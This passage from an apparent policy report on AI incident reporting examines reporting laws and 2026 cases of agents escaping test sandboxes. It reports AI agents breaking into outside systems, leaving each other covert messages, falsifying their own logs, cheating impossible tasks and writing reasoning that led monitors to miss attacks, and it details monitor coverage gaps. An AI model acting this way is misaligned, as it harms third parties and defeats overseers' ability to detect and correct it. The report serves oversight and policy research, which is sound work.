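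The main estimates used other data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to all chatbots, which they estimated had about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that its default model gave an undesired reply 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that. The harm estimate for 2024 is therefore 60% of 4 million, or 2.4 million. The same calculation, done month by month, gives about 4 million for 2025.

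The method's label for this combination of growing use and falling harm per conversation is "Mitigating", and its recommended response is continued monitoring, because a failure of the safeguards could reverse the pattern. In the simulation that produced this pattern in 58.6% of runs, another 9.8% were "Escalating", meaning that harm per conversation rose while use grew or held steady. In the remaining 31.6%, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

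The incident databases had almost no influence on this result. The weights would have been practically the same if the search had found nothing, because a minimum of 10,014 hardly constrains an estimate of 4 million. The result depends on figures from one company, OpenAI, even though its share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period. OpenAI also measured undesired replies on conversations it called "challenging". If ordinary conversations about self-harm are easier to handle, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are too high, though the direction of the trend could still be right.

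The paper finds the trend unclassifiable in two other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and their failed attempts go unreported. Declining to classify such cases is still useful because it shows a regulator which data to request.

### Uses of an incomplete catalogue

One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. The Registry contains 77 records in which an agent acted without provocation from an attacker and somebody suffered a real consequence. These records are evidence against a company's claim that such failures are hypothetical. A quotation from a source does not prove every detail of an event, but Kumar and colleagues rate the evidence as strong for 457 of the 487 records.

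A catalogue can also set a minimum for the number of events, once duplicates are removed. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum, because so many others are missing. That is surely right for bad replies about self-harm. It is less safe for rare, widely reported events, where duplicates may outnumber missing cases.

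Perhaps the best use of a catalogue is to suggest what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared the Registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker has planted instructions in material that the agent reads, so none resembles the 92 failures in the Registry that had no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something unprompted. The deletion of Maria Jansen's file had no attacker either. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still confuse two customers with the same name. One real example of such a failure is enough to design a test, even though nobody knows how common these failures are.

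### Legal thresholds and deadlines

A legal duty to report could in principle fill some gaps in public databases, since developers know about events that never reach the press, but the current duties are narrow.

| Law | Who must report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay |
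| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring software | "Serious incident" | At most 15 days after becoming aware, less for the gravest cases |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours |
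| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set Article 55 to apply from August 2025 and Article 73 from August 2026, though the European Commission has since sought to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Reports under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office, and those under Article 73 go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the two sets. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws follow at the start of 2027.

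The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that lawmakers narrowed some categories from earlier drafts to events that "actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

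The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model also has the most influence over whether this kind is recorded, because the developer has to report the deception only after discovering it, and is less likely to discover it if the model deceives well.

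A deadline that runs from discovery does not limit how long an event can go unnoticed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but a company following the same timetable could still meet a deadline of 15 days from discovery.

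Such a deadline also makes careful developers look worse. Suppose two developers each have 40 reportable events in a year. The first reviews nearly all of its transcripts and finds 30, while the second reviews few and finds five. Both obey the law if they promptly report what they found, but the more careful developer then appears six times as dangerous.

There is also no routine check on whether developers report what they find. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must give lawmakers a yearly summary. If the first summary lists no incidents, that may be because developers noticed little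 or judged that nothing they noticed met the definition.

### A breach below the threshold

The first prominent test of these laws came in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local, reports that Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

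KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not apply. The breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic loss, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable, because the exclusion applies only to the law's deception category and only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", while OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deception of the developer. Even so, the law would have required a report only if this had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that.

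Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That would have helped little in this case, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before anyone knew whose agents were behind it.

OpenAI informed the EU of the breach. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and the breach arguably caused none of these. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

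Fischer and Presta find that no escape of an AI agent so far has clearly met the standard in the American state laws. Developers have therefore largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has since apologised for its handling of the Australian case. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

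A company's silence can be weak evidence that it has had no incidents. As of KQED's July 2026 article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. By September, Mission Local had added Meta to the list of companies whose systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms once OpenAI's became known. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show an increase in late summer and autumn, but some of that increase would be older incidents that people found because they had started looking.

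### The federal steps of October 2026

One such search preceded a change in federal policy. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online. The department processed none of the applications.

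The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the task force regards this as a national security obligation. The task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

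The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises its operator's rules or safeguards. This definition is much broader than California's because it does not require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also has a separate category for near misses and provides channels for sharing both kinds of event with the government.

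An event does not count as a control incident if its primary cause was an outsider directing the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. Applying this rule requires someone to establish what prompted the agent to act, and the agent's logs may be the only evidence. The guidance therefore recommends that developers keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what the agent did. Because the guidance is voluntary, the number of reports will depend partly on how many developers follow it.

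### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends broader mandatory reporting that covers near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would remove most of the doubt about cases like the Hugging Face breach. Serious enough events would require an independent investigation. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent behind it, and rules on which data developers must keep. Both would help record incidents that are now lost because nobody can attribute them or the transcript no longer exists. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and regulators would check that they had done so and make sure other companies learned from the failures.

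One objection is that such duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in one round of tests, and a large developer runs far more tests than METR. Many of those solutions could count as near misses, depending on the definition. A workable definition is hard to write. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and, four years later, had still not settled what counts as a reportable one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their working definition but note that AI incidents had no agreed definition either.

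The volume of reports seems manageable if regulators sort them early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats this sorting as one of the first choices California has to make. A regulator could ask for a full account of serious events and only a line or two on the rest. Disruption to the statistics is harder to avoid. When near misses become reportable, the number of reports will jump, and comparisons with earlier years will be as unreliable as comparisons of crash reports from before and after NHTSA changed its rules in June 2025.

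The more troubling objection is that wider reporting duties could discourage developers from looking for incidents. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". A developer that expects a lawsuit may prefer not to search old transcripts for similar events, and under a law whose deadline starts at discovery, it would owe no report on anything it did not find.

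GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Aviation's waiver of penalties is a precedent, and it makes pilots more willing to report. But a pilot usually knows about a mistake without searching for it. A safe harbour gives a developer more reason to report what it has found than to look for problems, because an event that nobody discovers already carries little legal risk.

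A minimum standard for monitoring would address this more directly. It could, for example, require reviewing a random sample of transcripts and reporting the sample size with the findings. None of GovAI's seven headline recommendations requires this, although its rule on preserving data would at least let investigators search that data later. Reporting the sample size would also give regulators a denominator, which no current reporting law requires.

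Even much stricter rules for large developers would leave out many agents. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that anyone can run an openly available model on their own computers. If the insurance broker's office agent ran on such a model, the model's developer would have no transcript of the day Maria Jansen's file disappeared. The broker or its software supplier might have one, but the American state laws don't require either of them to report.

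## Evidence from companies' logs of AI agents

A company that stores its agents' transcripts can search them for incidents that nobody reported, and search them again when it learns of a new kind of failure, much as the FDA can use old medical records to answer a new question. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reviewed their old logs on a large scale, and the number of known incidents grew as they did so.

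### What a log contains

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into flaws in the system's design, circumstances of the task, and the agent's errors in understanding the task or carrying it out. Any of these could explain the loss of Maria Jansen's file. The supplier's standing instructions may have discouraged the agent from asking questions, the search tool may have returned only one of the two customers, or the agent may have seen both and picked the wrong one. The deletion looks the same in each case, so the investigator needs more than a list of the agent's actions and has to look for the cause elsewhere in the log.

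| Part of a full log | Where it comes from | What it could show about the deleted file |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user and the supplier's standing instructions | Whether the clerk specified which Maria Jansen |
| Written reasoning | The agent | The agent's stated grounds for choosing that file |
| Tool calls | The agent writes them and other software carries them out | Which file the agent asked to delete |
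| Results | The tool | Whether the search returned one customer or two |
| Version | The supplier's settings | Whether an update had just changed the agent |
| Permissions | The system that controls access | Whether deletions needed a person's approval |
| Closing summary | The agent | What the clerk read afterwards |

The agent doesn't choose the wording of the results, version and permissions in a log, so these are usually better evidence than its reasoning and summary. A tool call falls in between, because the agent writes the request but other software has to record whether an action such as a deletion went through.

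Faults in scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its requests to tools, can look like mistakes by the agent. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. A log of only what reached the agent would omit the missing messages, and a log of only what the tool produced would make the agent appear to have ignored them, so an investigator needs both.

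Even a complete transcript may not show what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together caused the problem. Conversation logs could show the flattery but not the training changes. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have documentation of the system and its tools as well as activity logs. Much of this information is too sensitive for a public database, so they distinguish between what an incident report should include and what companies should keep and provide on request.

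Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor the system after release. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that tidies an insurance broker's customer files would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules might not apply to it even where they are in force.

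### Gaps before the search begins

A supplier's logs don't include sessions from customers who have arranged for no storage, or from people who run an open model on their own computers. Suppliers that keep logs for only a short time also delete some sessions before anyone thinks to search them.

Privacy rules can also limit who reads the transcripts that remain. IT Brief UK describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. In standard deployments the monitor sees the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, but people see only the interactions that the monitor flags. This protects employees from having colleagues read all their work, but the people who check the alerts cannot notice what the monitor missed unless they also read a random sample.

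A random sample can show how common a failure is, but it is likely to miss rare events. If five sessions in a million contain a break-in, a reviewer who reads a random 1% has only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. A scan of every transcript could find all five, but the share of break-ins that such a scan detects is usually unknown.

Faults in monitoring can go unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, had an eleven-month gap that the company did not notice at the time. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier risk assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The lack of alerts during those months was not evidence that there had been no incidents in whatever the classifier failed to cover.

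### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic's searches covered tests of its models' hacking ability. In each test, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup error had left some test environments connected.

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | About 141,000 | Three incidents, which Anthropic described on 30 July 2026 |
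| A set with internet access that the first search had missed | Not stated | A fourth incident, from January 2026 |
| Training, testing and other logs | About 481 million | The same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity |

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In the third, an internal research model broke into unrelated parties' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real.

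Anthropic says it used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material, because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had too many transcripts to review by hand. The search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Without that investigation, Anthropic might still believe there had been three incidents.

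The fourth incident had gone unrecognised for about seven months. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the evidence could have disappeared before anyone searched for it. The evidence certainly would have disappeared if Anthropic had kept the transcripts for only 30 days, as it has by default with customers' conversations. Long retention does reduce customers' privacy, but test transcripts contain much less private information, and a developer has little reason to delete them early.

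Anthropic also changed its mind about what had caused the first three incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The company now thinks it should have been more cautious about inferring the models' beliefs from their statements.

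One reason for the change was an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A database that sorts incidents by cause might have listed these three incidents under faulty test environments in July and under faulty model behaviour a few months later, with no change in the total.

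### How reassuring is the scan of 481 million?

The third search was about 3,400 times as large as the first. It included logs from subagents, which Anthropic's routine monitoring had sometimes missed, and from training and tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9% of the total, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. If Claude models had often broken into outside systems during training or testing, a search this large should have found more cases.

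A rough calculation supports that. The scan found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. If it detects each such incident independently with probability s, the chance of finding all four is s⁴, which falls to 5% when s is about 47%, so 47% is a pessimistic estimate of the detection rate. Even at that rate, if there had been five more incidents, the scan would have had a 96% chance of detecting at least one, but it found no others.

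The calculation is too generous in one respect, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and it applies only to incidents that resemble them. Each of the runs behind the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and involved attacks on outside systems, so it left many network addresses in the transcript. The deletion of Maria Jansen's file would have left no network addresses, so the first stage would have set that transcript aside along with about 472 million others, and Claude would never have reviewed it. For incidents of that kind, s could be close to zero however many transcripts the company scans.

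Passing the first stage doesn't guarantee detection either. Claude was reviewing transcripts written by other Claude models, and when Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. A reviewer who reads the results before the reasoning, or without it, may therefore judge them better, but would also lose context that sometimes explains an innocent action.

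The scan also provides little evidence about customers' use, because the sources Anthropic names come mainly from its own testing and training. The four incidents leave out one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own test of Mythos 5. Anthropic also did not rule out less severe incidents. It separately disclosed the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which may have been less severe by its standards or may have fallen outside the search.

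The scan is therefore good evidence that other break-ins like the four are rare or absent in the transcripts it covered, but it provides little evidence that quiet errors are rare inside the systems an agent is allowed to use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they noticed they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages they were allowed to install.

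*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. The board had been active for more than two days when the attack began on 11 July, so any monitoring OpenAI had in place did not stop the agents in time.

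Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its logs recorded the agents' actions independently of anything the agents wrote about themselves, as a mail gateway records an unapproved email. But the evidence of why the agents attacked and how they coordinated was in OpenAI's data, so explaining the attack required both companies' records. If the agents had attacked a small firm that kept few logs, OpenAI would have had to discover the attack on its own.

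The investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI had to invite them back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to provide a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. A small fraction of the agents' communication was still missing at the end, some of it from minor message boards.

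The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of messages and never found out why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They were experienced researchers with a cooperative company and a known event to investigate, yet they took weeks to settle what some of the records meant. A routine scan that spends a few moments on each transcript cannot be expected to do as well.

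Much of this incident would also be hard to see in any single transcript. One agent reading a list of software packages looks harmless, and the scale of the joint effort becomes clear only when someone compares many runs or finds the board. A filter for public network addresses, like the first stage of Anthropic's scan, would probably have flagged the attack but might have missed the two days of preparation, because the agents were writing to a store inside OpenAI's network. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts.

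A database would probably list this event as one incident, but 700 agents took part, which would be 2% of the total if OpenAI had launched 35,000. Both counts are correct, but the 700 should not be treated as independent failures, because the agents recruited and instructed each other. For the same reason, the rule of three is unreliable when agents can communicate. It assumes that each clean session is separate evidence of safety, whereas here a single message board drew hundreds of runs into the same attack.

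Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI gave them unusually wide access. Still, the companies with the most to disclose can decide whether to allow a second investigation.

### OpenAI's growing count

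On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for employees to report safety problems internally. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the six as the first disclosures under a new framework. Over the next ten days it emerged that the company's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including US government sites.

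Ten days after OpenAI's six disclosures, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. The two figures count different things, so the increase does not show that agents' behaviour got worse. The six disclosures were events that OpenAI had investigated and chosen to publish, while the larger figure covered any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts.

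Many of the episodes happened in tests, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mills cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape from its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not otherwise solve. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Large developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so the number of episodes depends heavily on how much they test and how hard they make the tests. A developer that stopped trying to provoke its models would record far fewer episodes.

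Most of the episodes had no known harm, and many would at most be near misses under the definitions used for incident databases, but developers may have missed some harm. A developer can check an unsuccessful escape from a sandbox fairly easily because it controls the sandbox, while harm to an outside website may be visible only to the people who run it. The reviews were also still going on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and Mills's sources thought the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

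The figure mixes tests with real use, so it is almost useless as a measure of risk to the public. The article does not give a breakdown, which would help a great deal. If 29,900 of 30,000 episodes came from deliberate provocation and 100 from ordinary work, the 100 would be more worrying, and an analyst would want to know how many ordinary sessions the companies had searched to find them. OpenAI evidently did not regard the findings as an artefact of testing, since it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

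### How much of the traffic monitors cover

These searches looked back at stored logs. Routine monitoring could find incidents sooner if it covers the work in which they happen. In its 2026 account of monitoring internal coding agents, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was not covered, mostly in custom or local setups. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that, in July 2026, 99.2% of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic in which internal programs called OpenAI's stronger models directly.

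The two accounts are largely compatible, because OpenAI's figure was for coding agents and METR also looked at other work. But for coding alone, METR's estimate of the uncovered share was at least eight times OpenAI's, although the dates and definitions may differ. The more important gap is in the direct traffic. If a quarter of that traffic was not eligible for monitoring and incidents were spread evenly across it, even a perfect monitor would have missed a quarter of the incidents there. The monitor would have missed more if engineers used direct access for their more unusual experiments.

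Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons. Four companies gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company then decided which parts METR could publish, so one with poor monitoring coverage could ask METR to leave out its coverage figure.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use evidence from their logs in broader arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developer intended. Anthropic argues, in part, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent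 most of the harm if something did go wrong inside the company.

The argument from experience relies on a record of past incidents, so it is only as strong as the chance that earlier problems would have been noticed. In Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, a model broke into outside systems in January, and the company still did not know about it when it described the other three incidents in July. None of the four incidents was catastrophic, and severe misalignment throughout a model might be easier to notice than a few bad test runs. But a model with hidden aims would have a reason to avoid leaving evidence.

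In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training worked. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

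Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine transcripts themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company commented.

Their reason for agreeing depends much less on the logs than Anthropic's argument from experience does. A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whether or not anybody is watching. The developer still has to measure the model's abilities correctly, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Limited capability is also a temporary reason for confidence. As models become more capable, a developer will need better evidence that its monitoring would reveal a problem, and more transcripts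 in which the same monitoring found nothing will not provide it.

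## Evidence that AI systems alter what is recorded about them

An agent writes part of its own transcript, so it can affect what a monitor, user or investigator concludes. In some cases an agent's reasoning misled a monitor without any apparent plan to deceive, and in others agents falsified records on purpose. The evidence comes from real use, companies' internal tests, and scenarios that researchers constructed to provoke bad behaviour. Failures in these constructed scenarios are weak evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere.

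### Three incidents replayed through the monitors

After finding break-ins in its old test logs, Anthropic ran three of the transcripts through its monitors to see which would have raised an alarm. Its live blocking monitors, which halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic gives no detection rates. It had built these monitors only recently, to detect this kind of escape, so they may do less well on failures nobody has anticipated.

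The company tested two other monitors in more detail. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks each action before it happens and can block it. An offline monitor reviews stored transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, and it normally reads the model's reasoning.

| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
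| Offline monitor with the reasoning: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Caught the incident, share not given |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning: actions flagged | About 50% | Not given | None |

The offline monitor treated the publication of the malicious package as harmless because of Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The run had nearly 1,900 actions, so even 1% could be about 19 flags. Anthropic still concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident, presumably because so few flags would look like false alarms.

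For the internal research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. This model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had broken into a real company's system, which is why the monitor caught it. It was hard to tell from the actions and results alone that anyone had been harmed. A company therefore cannot solve the problem by always hiding the reasoning from its monitors or always showing it. It could review each transcript with and without the reasoning and investigate if either review raised a flag, but this would produce more false alarms.

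The Mythos 5 replay comes close to directly testing whether an AI system affects what is recorded about it. The event and the monitor stayed the same, and only the text the agent wrote changed. The share of flagged actions differed about fiftyfold.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and no attempt to conceal evidence. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave weak hints of unspoken doubt. Of the 234 actions for which the written reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools detected an internal signal that it was real in 44 (19%). These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive. The monitor misses the incident, and it goes uncounted, whether or not the model believed its reasoning.

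The incidents happened in internal testing, but the companies the models broke into were real. An office agent might mislead a monitor in the same way by writing that Maria Jansen had closed her account, but nobody has run this replay on ordinary office work.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's staff initially gave the models' reasoning a lot of weight too. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the models' belief that they were in a simulation as arguably reasonable.

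The July account did mention evidence against this reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", before deciding that the internet it could reach was simulated. It based that decision partly on the systems giving the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging, although that was the correct year.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, partly because of an experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies saw each result in isolation and judged that 79% of the results were probably signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1% of actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and had not addressed the question for the rest.

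The later work also weakened a reassuring point in the July account, that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. When Anthropic restarted that model from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, while warning against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

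The revised explanation still depends partly on the models' own words. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also relied on AI models to classify much of the text. The replays are a useful check because researchers can edit the evidence and watch what the model does, without asking it to explain itself. A small software supplier would probably not run such experiments, and might never revise its first explanation.

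### Asking the agent what happened

People who investigate an incident can question the agent, but its answers may depend on when and how they ask. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

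The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described them as private notes that the operators would not read, compared with 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, but says the effect is not large. The wording of the questions also affected the answers in other ways, so the difference may not be due only to the lack of a human reader.

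When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

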